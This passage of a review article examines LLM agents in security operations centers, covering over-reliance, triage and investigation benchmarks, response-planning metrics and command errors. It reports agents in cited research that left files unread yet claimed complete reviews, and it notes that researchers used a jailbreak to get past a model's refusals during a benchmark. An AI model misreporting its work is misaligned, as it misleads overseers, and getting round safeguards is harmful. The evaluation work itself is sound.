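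The explanation fits the backup case well, but a lack of information about an organisation doesn't explain why a model would describe malware that does not exist. Thurner and colleagues warn that the participants, who are experts in security but not in LLMs, may misattribute some failures. What a model does when it lacks a fact also matters. The university agent mostly declined to commit to a verdict on the tunnels, which took up some of an analyst's time. An agent that called them malicious and blocked them would have cut off students who had done nothing wrong.

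Few security operations centers seem to be fixing the problem. Nearly all the participants mentioned retrieving relevant documents to include in the prompt, but only one reported doing so.

### Accountability and habit

A CISO in the interviews asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible if an LLM made a mistake. The interviewee added that a customer whose files had been encrypted by ransomware would want an answer and would not care about the technology. Six of the Reddit posts made a similar point, some of them about legal or regulatory consequences.

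This reason is organisational. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but that would not settle who had approved the actions that went wrong. An automated playbook can also isolate the wrong machine, but somebody wrote the playbook, and usually somebody approved it. When an LLM agent generates an action during an attack, nobody has approved that step unless a person reviews it first.

Interview participants rated over-reliance as the highest of the five risks they discussed, above hallucination, and attributed it mostly to human factors such as time pressure, fatigue and inexperience. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that when a model works well, people may skip a review because it is easier, then keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it. This can happen even in a SOC that formally requires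 human approval.

Their main fear was that an analyst would accept a wrong "harmless" verdict and miss an attack. As one CISO put it, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A majority therefore wanted LLMs to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That is sensible when the LLM only advises, but if it acted alone, most of the machines it isolated would be healthy, because attacks are rare. A SOC that later removes the reviewer would also have to retune the model.

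### The cost of checking

Supervision only makes sense if checking the model's work takes less effort than doing the work. Practitioners' experiences differ widely. One Reddit poster, whose organisation had replaced its orchestration platform with an LLM-driven workflow, said the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Another, a senior analyst, said an LLM pipeline had cut the average triage time from about 45 minutes to under two. That pipeline prepares an analysis but is not allowed to act. Nath and colleagues could not verify either account.

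The university study suggests one reason for the difference. The first version of the agent reported its query results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were reluctant to rely on it, and one insisted on rerunning every query by hand. They used the agent on three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then added a program that opens the page behind each lookup and attaches a screenshot to the draft. Over the next two months, analysts used the agent on 105 tickets and reused at least some of the screenshots on 95 of them. Screenshots are more persuasive than the model's text because the model has no means of producing them itself.

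Three tickets are too few for a fair comparison, and growing familiarity may explain some of the change. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time per ticket, but that range is based on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes.

If this result holds elsewhere, the effort needed for checking depends largely on how the tool presents its evidence, which a SOC or vendor can change without modifying the model. But a screenshot showing that a reputation service lists an address as malicious can't confirm that isolating a particular server is the right response.

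### Teams that do delegate

Some organisations have gone further. A self-described CISO on Reddit reported that an LLM-powered engine rates incident severity and then isolates computers, runs full scans or disables suspicious accounts on its own. Another poster's team lets LLMs assess noisy, low-impact alerts and sends only the outliers to a person. A third said their company had let go all eight front-line analysts because playbooks handled almost everything, and later gave the remaining manual task, reviewing phishing reports, to an AI tool.

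In a study by Thurner and colleagues, the CISO of an international company with more than 150,000 employees said the company already uses an LLM application to automate parts of incident response, such as triage of "impossible traveller" alerts. These alerts occur when an account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The CISOs in the study argued that the number of alerts makes automation essential.

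An analyst in the same study gave a different argument for delegation, that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong classification. If the system locks an account by mistake, an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst considered automated actions too risky. Each could be right about different actions. Losing access for a day is a nuisance for most office workers, but it could be serious for the administrator who is supposed to be stopping the attack.

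Vendors promise much more than most of these teams have tried. Practitioners on Reddit named 30 security-specific LLM products, and vendors market about half of them as "AI SOC analysts" that can take over front-line work. In 20 posts, the writer or their organisation had evaluated such tools but not adopted them, mainly because of performance and cost. Microsoft Security Copilot was mentioned most often, and 25 of 33 opinions of it were negative. In 11 posts, practitioners preferred traditional automation because they considered it simpler and cheaper and thought it already did many SOC tasks well. For an impossible-traveller alert, for example, a fixed rule can calculate whether the journey was possible. An LLM would presumably help only in weighing innocent explanations, such as an employee connecting through a server in another country.

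The tasks these teams describe delegating are mostly routine, and staff can usually undo any action the system takes. This resembles the case for letting conventional tools act alone, except that none of the teams' accounts includes an error rate.

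## Errors in judging alerts and describing incidents

An LLM agent that misreads the evidence can carry out every later step correctly and still make things worse. In the CryptoDefense case, suppose the agent searches only one of the two subnetworks for other infected machines, finds none and reports that the infection is confined to one server. Someone then wipes the server and restores its files, which is a sensible response to that report, but a second infected machine on the other subnetwork stays connected and can encrypt the files again.

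An agent judging an alert can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, and the missed attack is harder to notice. The person using a healthy computer will probably complain if the agent isolates it. But if the agent closes a real attack as harmless, the alert may receive no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out. The attack may surface later through another alert or through the damage it does. Until then, the SOC's records count the closure as correct, so a tool that misses attacks can look better in those records than one that raises false alarms.

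### What 99% accuracy can hide

If a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of them from real attacks, an LLM that judges 99% of the alerts correctly makes 100 mistakes a day. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those mistakes are missed attacks and how many are false alarms.

| | Attacks missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Closed alerts that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script that closes every alert | 20 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
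| LLM, worst case | 20 of 20 | 80 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LLM, middle case | 10 of 20 | 90 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| LLM, best case | 0 of 20 | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |

The 100 mistakes could include all 20 attacks, and a script that closes every alert unread would be more accurate than the LLM. Attack detectors have the same base-rate problem. It may be worse in practice, since *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a real SOC where only 0.01% of network alerts were associated with true attacks.

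When few closed alerts are attacks, rechecking a small random sample will probably find none of them. In the middle case, 10 of the 9,900 closed alerts are attacks. An analyst who rechecks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one attack, and would have to recheck about 2,600 for a 95% chance.

### Google's test of incident summaries

Writing up an incident after the investigation looks easier than triage because analysts have already collected the evidence. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) chose to study this task at Google partly because the ticket, the running record of an investigation, already contains everything a summary needs. Between July and December 2024, they recruited 18 Google security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience.

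The researchers selected 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, coin mining (using a hijacked machine to generate cryptocurrency), exposed credentials, malware and phishing. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, each ticket without its final summary and asked it to write one. Fifteen analysts then read the tickets and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They saw the two summaries in random order.

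In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 128 times (61%) and the model's 83 times (39%). They said the model left out important details in 73 comparisons (35%) and made factual errors in 89 (42%). Each incident came up about four times, so these percentages are shares of comparisons, not of summaries.

Human summaries also omitted relevant details. In 87 comparisons (41%), analysts praised the model's summary for including relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked. The two differed much more clearly in factual errors, as analysts criticised the facts in the human summary only nine times (4%). Analysts preferred the human summary in 79% of malware comparisons but were about evenly split on phishing and coin mining.

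Some of the errors could easily have misdirected a response. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, but the malware's first stage had run and only the second had not. A colleague who believed the summary would have no reason to look for what the first stage had changed. Another summary gave an internal codename for the incident as the name of the malware. A third stated that the project's owner was working to improve security, which the ticket did not mention.

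The prompt requested two or three sentences and instructed the model to avoid technical words, which may explain some of the omissions. It also instructed the model to stick to facts and make no assumptions, so the prompt can't explain the invented facts.

The results were much better when a person edited the model's draft. In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 drafts and corrected at least one factual error in 59% of them. The median edit changed 27% of the text. Two analysts new to the study then each compared all 75 edited summaries with the original human-written ones. Across the 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited summary in 116 (77%) and the human-written one in 17 (11%), and rated the two equal in the other 17.

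That 77% probably overstates the LLM's contribution. Analysts wrote the original summaries during their normal work, perhaps in a hurry, but wrote the edited ones in a paid experiment. The final evaluation left out the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment, which would have been a fairer comparison. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance.

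Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. *LODESTONE* (2026) reports a newer test of written incident reports, although its task is harder because the agent must first find the attack in a noisy record of system events. The best general-purpose agent, running GLM-5.3, scored 57% for its descriptions of the attacks. It filed no report in 16 of 54 runs because it exceeded the model's context limit or made a badly formed tool call. A missing report counted as an empty one, so if all runs carry equal weight, the 38 reports it filed scored about 81% on average. A specialised system built by the same researchers scored 82%. On these figures, the newer model's main problem was failing to finish, which a SOC would at least notice.

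### Attacks that agents close as harmless

Triage is harder to test than summarising because the agent has to decide what to look for. Tsegai and colleagues built a triage benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM platform. It contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack. The agent receives one alert, searches the surrounding records, and either closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

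The researchers tested five common agent designs, all running the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The simplest makes up to three searches and then answers. Others search step by step, take a majority vote over several investigations or review their own conclusions. The simplest design missed the fewest attack alerts, at 40.4%. The design that writes its own checking questions missed the most, at 70.2%, even though it used more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest.

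Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned nothing. The step-by-step design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the search was wrong. An agent that looked for connections to 222.88.205.195 in the wrong hour would find none, however many machines were infected. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise, so the empty searches may not have caused all of these misses. None of the five designs checked whether the agent had searched enough before it closed an alert.

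Agents in other fields make similar mistakes. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) cites research in which frontier agents, asked to review a set of files, left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

Asking the agent to check its own work reduced its accuracy in ALERT-BENCH. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The first design made most of its changes without any new evidence, so it was mainly reinterpreting what it had already read.

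Tsegai and colleagues then built a sixth design, AIDA, with the same model. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, but may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or the search has been thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. GPT-4.1 could therefore miss two attacks in five or one in thirty, depending on how the surrounding software organised the investigation.

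AIDA's result probably overstates how well it judges alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for failed web requests, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A fixed instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. Of the other five attack alerts, AIDA missed all three service scans and one of the two cases of an intruder gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but a SOC would particularly want to catch an intruder who is already inside.

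In a second scenario with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, AIDA caught 95% of the attack alerts. It missed one because it searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. All three agents relied on this incomplete search, so their agreement added little evidence that the verdict was correct.

### Harmless activity that models call an attack

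*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. Its benchmark, AuditBench, puts the logs directly into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for them. The model receives the logs in 400-line chunks and judges whether each chunk shows an attack. The researchers tested five models from 2025.

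On logs from OpTC, a large public dataset, every model found all five attacks. They also flagged many of the 145 harmless chunks:

| Model | Harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% |

The perfect detection score is weak evidence that the last two models can recognize attacks. AuditBench counts an attack as found if the model flags any chunk of it, and a model that flags four chunks in five will nearly always do that. Judging by their explanations, the models reacted strongly to unusual names and high volumes of activity, both of which are common in ordinary administration.

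The same models did badly at tracing how an attacker moved from one machine to another, which responders need to know before they can fully contain an attack. The OpTC logs contained 19 such movements. Gemini 2.5 Flash found seven, the most of any model, and GPT-5 found one.

The two benchmarks suggest that whether an LLM leans towards false alarms or missed attacks depends a good deal on how it receives the evidence. Anand and colleagues found that the same changes to a prompt could improve one model's results and worsen another's. A SOC's old error rates may therefore not hold after it changes its model or prompt. Neither benchmark tests how models handle evidence that attackers plant to mislead them.

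### Working out what the attacker did

Once an alert looks real, someone has to find out which machines and accounts the attacker reached. Several benchmarks test this stage. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) comes mainly from Microsoft. SIABench, described in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), comes from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. APTInvestBench is by Wang and colleagues.

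| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Query 57 log tables to answer 589 questions about eight simulated attacks | Average reward from 0 to 1, with partial credit | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.606; GPT-5.1: 0.582 |
| SIABench | Answer 229 questions about 25 incidents from files, memory images and network traffic | Average share of questions right; incidents with every answer right | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 81.7%, 8 of 25; GPT-5: 80.7%, 5 of 25 |
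| APTInvestBench | Reconstruct an attack from logs, starting from one real lead and two false ones | Share of provable attacker actions that the report's cited records prove | Average of eleven LLMs: 25.0% |

On ExCyTIn-Bench, a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer still earns 0.4 if it contains the finding one step before the solution, 0.16 if it contains the finding two steps before, and so on. An average reward of 0.606 therefore means that the model answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly. Scores have risen quickly, from 0.293 for GPT-4o to 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* still cites 0.606 as the best result, but Claude Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, so the leading models of 2026 may well do better.

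SIABench shows how small errors add up over an investigation. Each incident has about nine questions, so a model can answer four in five correctly and still get something wrong in most incidents. Early errors can also cause later ones. If a model fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic, for example, it can't answer the later questions about what the PDF did.

Newer models also fail in a less visible way. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the SIABench questions and answered 19.2% incorrectly, while GPT-5 gave up on only 0.44% but answered 14.94% incorrectly. GPT-5 did better overall, but nearly all of its recorded failures were confident wrong answers, whereas an analyst can see when a model has given up. GPT-5 also rejected some tasks as policy violations, so the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that circumvents a model's restrictions, to complete the test. A SOC could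 encounter the same refusals during an attack.

APTInvestBench, the newest of the three, measures finding evidence separately from reporting it. On average, the eleven models retrieved enough records to prove 44.3% of the attacker's provable actions, but the records they cited in their reports proved only 25.0%. The test is strict, since a report can describe an action correctly and still cite too few records to prove it. The results were also less stable than the average suggests. When the researchers removed the network logs and kept only the records from individual machines, average coverage fell by 1.6 percentage points, but the reports no longer proved 35.5% of the actions they had proved before, although the remaining logs still contained the evidence.

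Multiple-choice tests reveal less about this kind of work. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests how well models interpret sandbox results and threat reports. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains that the benchmark scores both exact matches and partial overlap, which is the number of correct options chosen divided by the number of options that are either chosen or correct. If A and C are correct and a model picks A, B and C, it scores zero for an exact match and two-thirds for overlap. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticizes such questions because they don't require a model to extract evidence from raw logs. ALERT-BENCH suggests that many triage errors begin when models extract this evidence.

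### Reading a vendor's accuracy claim

Vendors of AI triage tools can define accuracy in several ways, and the definition often matters more than the number. For example, Microsoft's 99% figure for automatic attack disruption is precision, so it does not count missed attacks.

In triage, "accuracy" often means agreement with analysts, so a missed attack counts as a success if the tool and the analyst both closed the alert. Agreement also tends to be higher when analysts see the tool's verdict before giving their own, as they did in the university study described earlier. A buyer should ask whether the analysts judged the alerts independently, and whether anyone separately established which alerts were attacks. Benchmark researchers can establish this because they know which events the attack caused.

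The choice of alerts can raise the figure too. In the ALERT-BENCH sample, three detection rules produced 981 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and the most common one only flagged successful logins to a mail server. A tool that handled alerts from those three rules well would score highly whatever it did with the rest. A vendor can also leave out the alerts that the tool passed to a person, which are likely to be the hard ones.

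Even when accuracy is reported honestly, the more accurate tool can be the worse choice. Suppose two of the designs tested by Tsegai and colleagues had the same error rates in the SOC with 10,000 alerts and 20 attacks a day as they had in the test. The simplest design, which raised only one false alarm in the test, would miss about eight attacks and raise about ten false alarms a day, for an accuracy of 99.8%. AIDA would miss fewer than one attack a day on average but raise about 117 false alarms, for an accuracy of 98.8%. Most SOCs would still prefer AIDA as an adviser. Neither design would be a good choice to isolate machines without human approval, since AIDA would cut off more than a hundred healthy machines a day and the simplest design about ten.

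The most useful figure is the share of real attacks that the tool caught, reported with the total number of attacks. A tool that caught 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of similar attacks, with 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, it would have to catch 299 in a row. At one real attack a day, that would take about ten months, so a vendor will usually have to stage attacks. A buyer needs to know which attacks the vendor staged, because a tool that catches 299 noisy web scans may still miss an intruder using a stolen password.

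## Errors in planning the response

An LLM can diagnose an incident correctly and still plan a poor response. In the CryptoDefense case, a model that has identified the infected server might suggest scanning it for malware again, which achieves nothing new, or wiping it before anyone has imaged the drive, which could destroy the only copy of the decryption key. The main published measure of planning errors captures redundant actions much better than harmful ones.

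### What counts as a hallucinated action

Hammar and colleagues track a response with a *recovery state*, a list of six numbers with one for each stage:

s = (containment, assessment, preservation, eviction, hardening, restoration)

Each of the six numbers measures progress on one stage of the response, from 0 (no progress) to 1 (complete), so a response starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ends at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Isolating the infected server would move the state to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) if no other machine is infected. Blocking only some of the suspicious traffic might raise the first number to 0.5. In Hammar and colleagues' 2025 preprint, each stage was either complete or incomplete, and the prompt in the published version still describes the stages as "true" or "false".

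Every action takes some time, and the recovery time is the total for all actions until the state is complete. J(s) is the expected time still needed from state s if the same model keeps choosing the actions. An action taken in state sₜ is hallucinated if

J(sₜ) − E[J(sₜ₊₁)] = 0

where E is the average over the states the action could lead to. In other words, the action leaves the expected time to recovery unchanged. Because of the averaging, a sensible action does not become a hallucination just because it fails. A malware scan with a good chance of finding something shortens the expected recovery, even if it happens to find nothing.

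A hallucinated action is better defined as one that does not reduce the expected time left to recover. This definition includes harmful actions, which lengthen the recovery. Taken literally, the equation excludes them because they make the difference negative. But in their conference presentation, Hammar and colleagues describe a hallucinated action as one that makes no progress towards recovery, which includes harmful actions. Their mathematical argument also requires the wider definition, because they assume that every action outside the category shortens the recovery.

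This puts very different mistakes in one category. A repeated scan wastes a few minutes, while reconnecting an infected server can restart the attack. Some harmful actions also look like progress. For example, wiping the drive before imaging it completes the eviction stage but prevents preservation from ever reaching 1. Disconnecting a healthy server at the start of a response wouldn't lower any of the six numbers, because they are all still zero.

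### A comparison of four models

Hammar and colleagues tested their own system and three general-purpose models on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms. The logs came from controlled runs of real attacks, including ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and software exploits. Each model received the logs and a short description of the system that produced them, then proposed response actions, which the researchers compared with a reference plan. Each action counted as one time unit, or two if it included superfluous steps. The reference plan for the CryptoDefense incident has six actions, so the best possible score for that incident is 6.

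The general-purpose models all date from the first half of 2025. The researchers' own system uses a much smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of incidents and responses. They presented these results in February 2026:

| Model | Average recovery length | Failed recoveries | "% ineffective actions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | 13.46 | 3.00% | 8.40 |
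| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 3.30% | 11.12 |
| o3 | 17.28 | 4.21% | 12.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 17.09 | 4.48% | 11.99 |

The small model's recoveries were 17% shorter than Gemini's and 22% shorter than o3's, but it used lookahead, which the others apparently did not. Before each step, its software generated three candidate actions, used the model to simulate what would follow from each, and chose the one with the shortest predicted recovery. Without lookahead, the small model's average recovery length was 20.87, longer than that of any of the three large models.

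Fine-tuning may also have taught the small model to write the kind of answer the test rewards. Before fine-tuning, the model usually chose the right type of action, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and false negatives) of 0.93 out of 1, but it matched the specific reference action only 16% of the time. Fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning raised the match rate to 89%. Hammar and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the model adopting the style of the training examples. These figures come from a separate set of 500 incidents, but if the reference plans in the main test have a similar style, the large models were at a disadvantage.

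The researchers started with 500 training examples from a test network and used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to expand the set to 68,000. The small model was therefore trained mostly on output from two of the models it later outscored.

The small model's lead also varied by dataset. On CSLE-IDS-2024, which Hammar helped create, it averaged 12.41, against 16.71 for Gemini. At least three of the exploits in that dataset were also among the attacks behind the original 500 training examples. On the older and widely used CIC-IDS-2017, it averaged 12.78, against 12.71 for o3. The comparison is reasonable evidence that training and lookahead improve a small model's plans, but it only weakly supports the claim that small models plan better than large ones.

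### A percentage that may be a count

The last column of the table is hard to interpret. In every row, it equals the recovery length minus about five. The same is true of all 16 results for individual models and datasets, where the difference ranges from 4.95 to 5.18. There is no obvious reason why a true percentage would follow the recovery length so closely.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, a later paper by Gao, Hammar and Li that uses the same four datasets, mentions that the test plans typically have five actions. A likely explanation is therefore that the column shows how many time units a model used beyond those in a typical reference plan. If so, unnecessary work made up 62% of the fine-tuned model's recovery length and 69% to 71% of the others'. If the column really is a percentage, only about one in twelve of the fine-tuned model's actions was ineffective, which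 makes it hard to explain why its recoveries took more than 13 units.

There is some evidence for the percentage reading. In a separate experiment, Hammar and colleagues plot a measure with the same name on a scale up to 100. They do not define it alongside either set of results, so the question remains open. The recovery lengths are safer to use, and they suggest a lot of waste, since the reference plans have about five actions and even the best system took more than two and a half times as long as necessary.

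### What recovery length leaves out

Recovery length counts steps instead of minutes. In an example from Hammar and colleagues, containment and assessment take one minute together, imaging takes two hours, eviction and hardening take 25 minutes, and restoration takes five. The whole response takes 151 minutes, but its recovery length would be four. An unnecessary second image would add as much to the score as an unnecessary one-minute log search. The researchers chose abstract units because real durations vary between systems. This choice makes the scores easier to compare but less informative about any actual incident.

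The measure also ignores when a wasted step happens. If a plan runs a useless scan before isolating the server, the ransomware can keep encrypting shared folders during the scan. A plan that isolates the server first and runs the same scan last gets the same score.

Hammar and colleagues call the reference plans "ground truth" but do not say who wrote them; presumably they wrote them themselves. There is often more than one good plan. For example, a team can find a malicious process by reading logs or by examining the running processes, and a strict comparison with one reference plan could penalise a model that chose the other method. The prompt also lists the six stages in their ideal order, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model would, without being told, image a drive before wiping it.

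The published results combine the five false alarms with the real attacks. Separate results for the false alarms could have shown how often a model disrupts healthy systems, since the right response to a false alarm is usually to do very little.

None of the proposed actions ran on a live network. The closest test used two simulations, one of them CAGE-2, in which each action changed the simulated network. The LLM system performed about as well as PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error, in both recovery length and failed recoveries. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, while the LLM needed none. But an agent in a simulation can choose only actions the simulation supports, so this test could not reveal many of the mistakes a free-form plan might contain.

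### A later agent with a different judge

Gao and colleagues extended the same approach in an agent they presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on 50,000 examples from the earlier project's data. Their agent predicts the alerts that should follow each action. If the actual alerts differ noticeably, the agent sends both sets of alerts to GPT-5.2, a much larger model, to get a better guess at the attacker's tactics, and then plans again.

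The agent's average recovery length was 10.3, and 3% of its recoveries failed. Gao and colleagues describe its recoveries as up to 23% faster than those of frontier models, but that figure matches the improvement over the earlier 14-billion-parameter system, which averaged 13.46. The improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 36%.

Neither comparison evaluates the systems in the same way. The figures for the other systems are identical to those in the earlier paper, so Gao and colleagues probably did not rerun those systems. But they changed the scoring, counting a failed plan as 20 units and using GPT-5.2 to decide which actions were superfluous. The penalty for failures works against the new agent, but lenient judging by GPT-5.2 could account for some or all of the agent's lead. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent during planning, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice.

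The score also would not show that the agent's prompt for predicting the recovery state allows each stage to change from "false" to "true" but never back. If the agent restored a backup that contained the ransomware, its simulation would still treat the attack as contained. The agent might detect new alerts, but its alert predictions were least accurate when no attack was under way, with an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common attack patterns in the test data. Gao and colleagues explain that alerts during normal activity are false alarms with no pattern to learn.

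The agent was also slow, taking 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That might be acceptable for rebuilding a server but is too slow for containing ransomware that spreads within minutes. Recovery length does not include planning time, so this delay does not affect the agent's score.

### Plans that stop at the first fix

A plan can also be too short. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with ten compromised cloud servers, chosen to resemble incidents on 372 real servers. An agent receives a read-only copy of a server's disk and alerts and scan results from a security product. It must work out what happened and write a plan for fixing the server, including suggested commands. In July 2026 the researchers reported results for 23 models, all running in the same agent software.

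No model found every problem and planned a complete fix on any of the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning. All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to propose the obvious first fix but rarely completed the rest.

In one scenario, an attacker guesses a password, installs a program that mines cryptocurrency, and then adds a scheduled task, a login script and a system service that can restart malicious programs. A plan that only stops the mining program would end the visible problem, but the program could be running again within minutes. The models were also worse at detecting such footholds, averaging 58.8%, compared with 75.4% for the category that covers the intrusion itself.

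These results look much worse than the failure rates of 3% to 4.5% that Hammar and colleagues report. A likely reason is that SecRespond is more detailed, since newer models are unlikely to be worse planners. SecRespond has 280 checkpoints, or about 28 per server, whereas Hammar and colleagues treat eviction as a single stage. Planning in their system also ends when the model predicts that all six stages are complete, so it can end even if the model has overlooked the scheduled task.

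In SecRespond, three LLMs graded the reports against checkpoints that security experts had written, and nobody ran the proposed commands. A plan that describes the right fix but contains a faulty command could therefore score well. The test also can't show whether a fix would interrupt a service in use.

### How small error rates add up

Even a model that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can often produce a flawed plan. If each step has the same probability *p* of an error, and errors at different steps are independent, the share of plans with *n* steps that contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates in this table are assumptions, not measurements:

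| Error rate per step | Error-free plans, 6 steps | Error-free plans, 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97.0% | 93.7% |
| 2% | 88.6% | 76.9% |
| 6% | 69.0% | 44.7% |

At an error rate of 2% per step, about one six-step plan in nine contains an error. Keeping 99% of six-step plans free of errors would require a rate below 0.17% per step, or about one error in 600 steps. Longer plans need even lower rates, so unnecessary steps make a plan less reliable even if they are harmless in themselves, because each gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

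A 2% error rate is not especially pessimistic. Gao and colleagues trained a model that predicted the recovery state exactly right in 98% of 17,600 test cases. Those cases came from the same largely synthetic data as its training examples, so the model would probably do worse on a real network. To plan a response, it must also choose a suitable action after predicting the state.

Errors in a plan are rarely independent, partly because several steps can depend on the same information. If the model has the wrong address for the infected server, it will isolate, image and wipe the wrong machine. With an error rate of 6% per step, about 69% of six-step plans would be free of errors if the errors were independent. If all the errors instead came from misreadings that made every step of a plan wrong, the same error rate would leave 94% of plans free of errors.

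As in the SIABench investigations, an early error can also cause later ones. In both 14-billion-parameter systems, the model bases each action partly on its own estimate of the recovery state, so one wrong estimate can misdirect every later step. The formula still gives the right share of error-free plans if *p* is the error rate when all earlier steps were correct, but it does not show how many more errors follow the first.

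Incidents also differ in difficulty. If a model made no errors on half of all incidents and had an error rate of 12% per step on the other half, the average would again be 6%, but 73% of six-step plans would be error-free. A SOC that applies the formula to an average error rate will therefore tend to underestimate both how many plans are correct and how many errors the others contain.

An error in one step need not ruin the response if it is discovered before the next. For example, a search that unexpectedly finds a second infected machine can show that an earlier assumption was wrong. A system can also decline to act when it is unsure, as in the framework proposed in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026). But if the model checks its plan only against its own estimate of the situation, a mistake in that estimate can make a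 bad plan look consistent.

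## Invented commands, wrong targets and actions beyond the task

An agent must turn a sound plan into commands that work on a particular machine. In the CryptoDefense case, the first step is to cut off the server at 147.32.84.165 and block traffic to 222.88.205.195. To do this, an agent must choose a tool, get its options right, name the correct machine and limit the rule to the correct addresses. Current models write most single commands correctly, but many of their mistakes produce no error message, which is a particular problem in incident response.

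### How a correct plan becomes a wrong command

| Error | In the CryptoDefense case | What the SOC sees |
|---|---|---|
| The tool or option does not exist | The agent uses firewall commands from newer versions of Windows, which Windows XP lacks | Usually an error message |
| A valid command does something else | The agent turns on the Windows XP firewall, which filters only incoming connections | Apparent success, but the ransomware can still contact its operators |
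| The right command has the wrong target | The agent isolates 147.32.84.156 | Apparent success, then perhaps complaints from users of a healthy server |
| The range is too wide | The agent blocks 222.0.0.0/8, all 16.8 million addresses that begin with 222 | Apparent success, then scattered reports of websites that don't load |
| The report of success is false | The agent reports that the server is offline, but the isolation command failed | Apparent success until someone checks the server |

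An invented option is usually the least harmful of these errors, because the program rejects the command and the agent can try again. Retrying takes time, though, which matters while files are being encrypted. A rejected command can also lead to serious damage in a script, because Bash, the usual command line on Linux, normally continues to the next line after one fails. If a script images a drive and then wipes it, an invented option in the imaging line makes the imaging fail with an error message, but the script still wipes the drive.

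A script that handles unusual file names badly can run partway and leave a system in an inconsistent state before anyone notices. *BashCoder-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write Bash, therefore treats such scripts as more dangerous than scripts that fail outright.

Isolating the wrong server takes a healthy machine offline and leaves the infected one connected. The isolation tool can't detect the mistake if both addresses belong to real machines. The harm from targeting too wide a range depends on the action. A SOC can remove a firewall rule in minutes, but it can't easily reverse a deletion that covered too many folders.

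### Writing shell commands

Researchers can measure some of these errors by running a model's commands and examining the results. This is much better than comparing the commands' text with a reference answer, because one different option can completely change what a command does, and two commands with no words in common can do the same thing.

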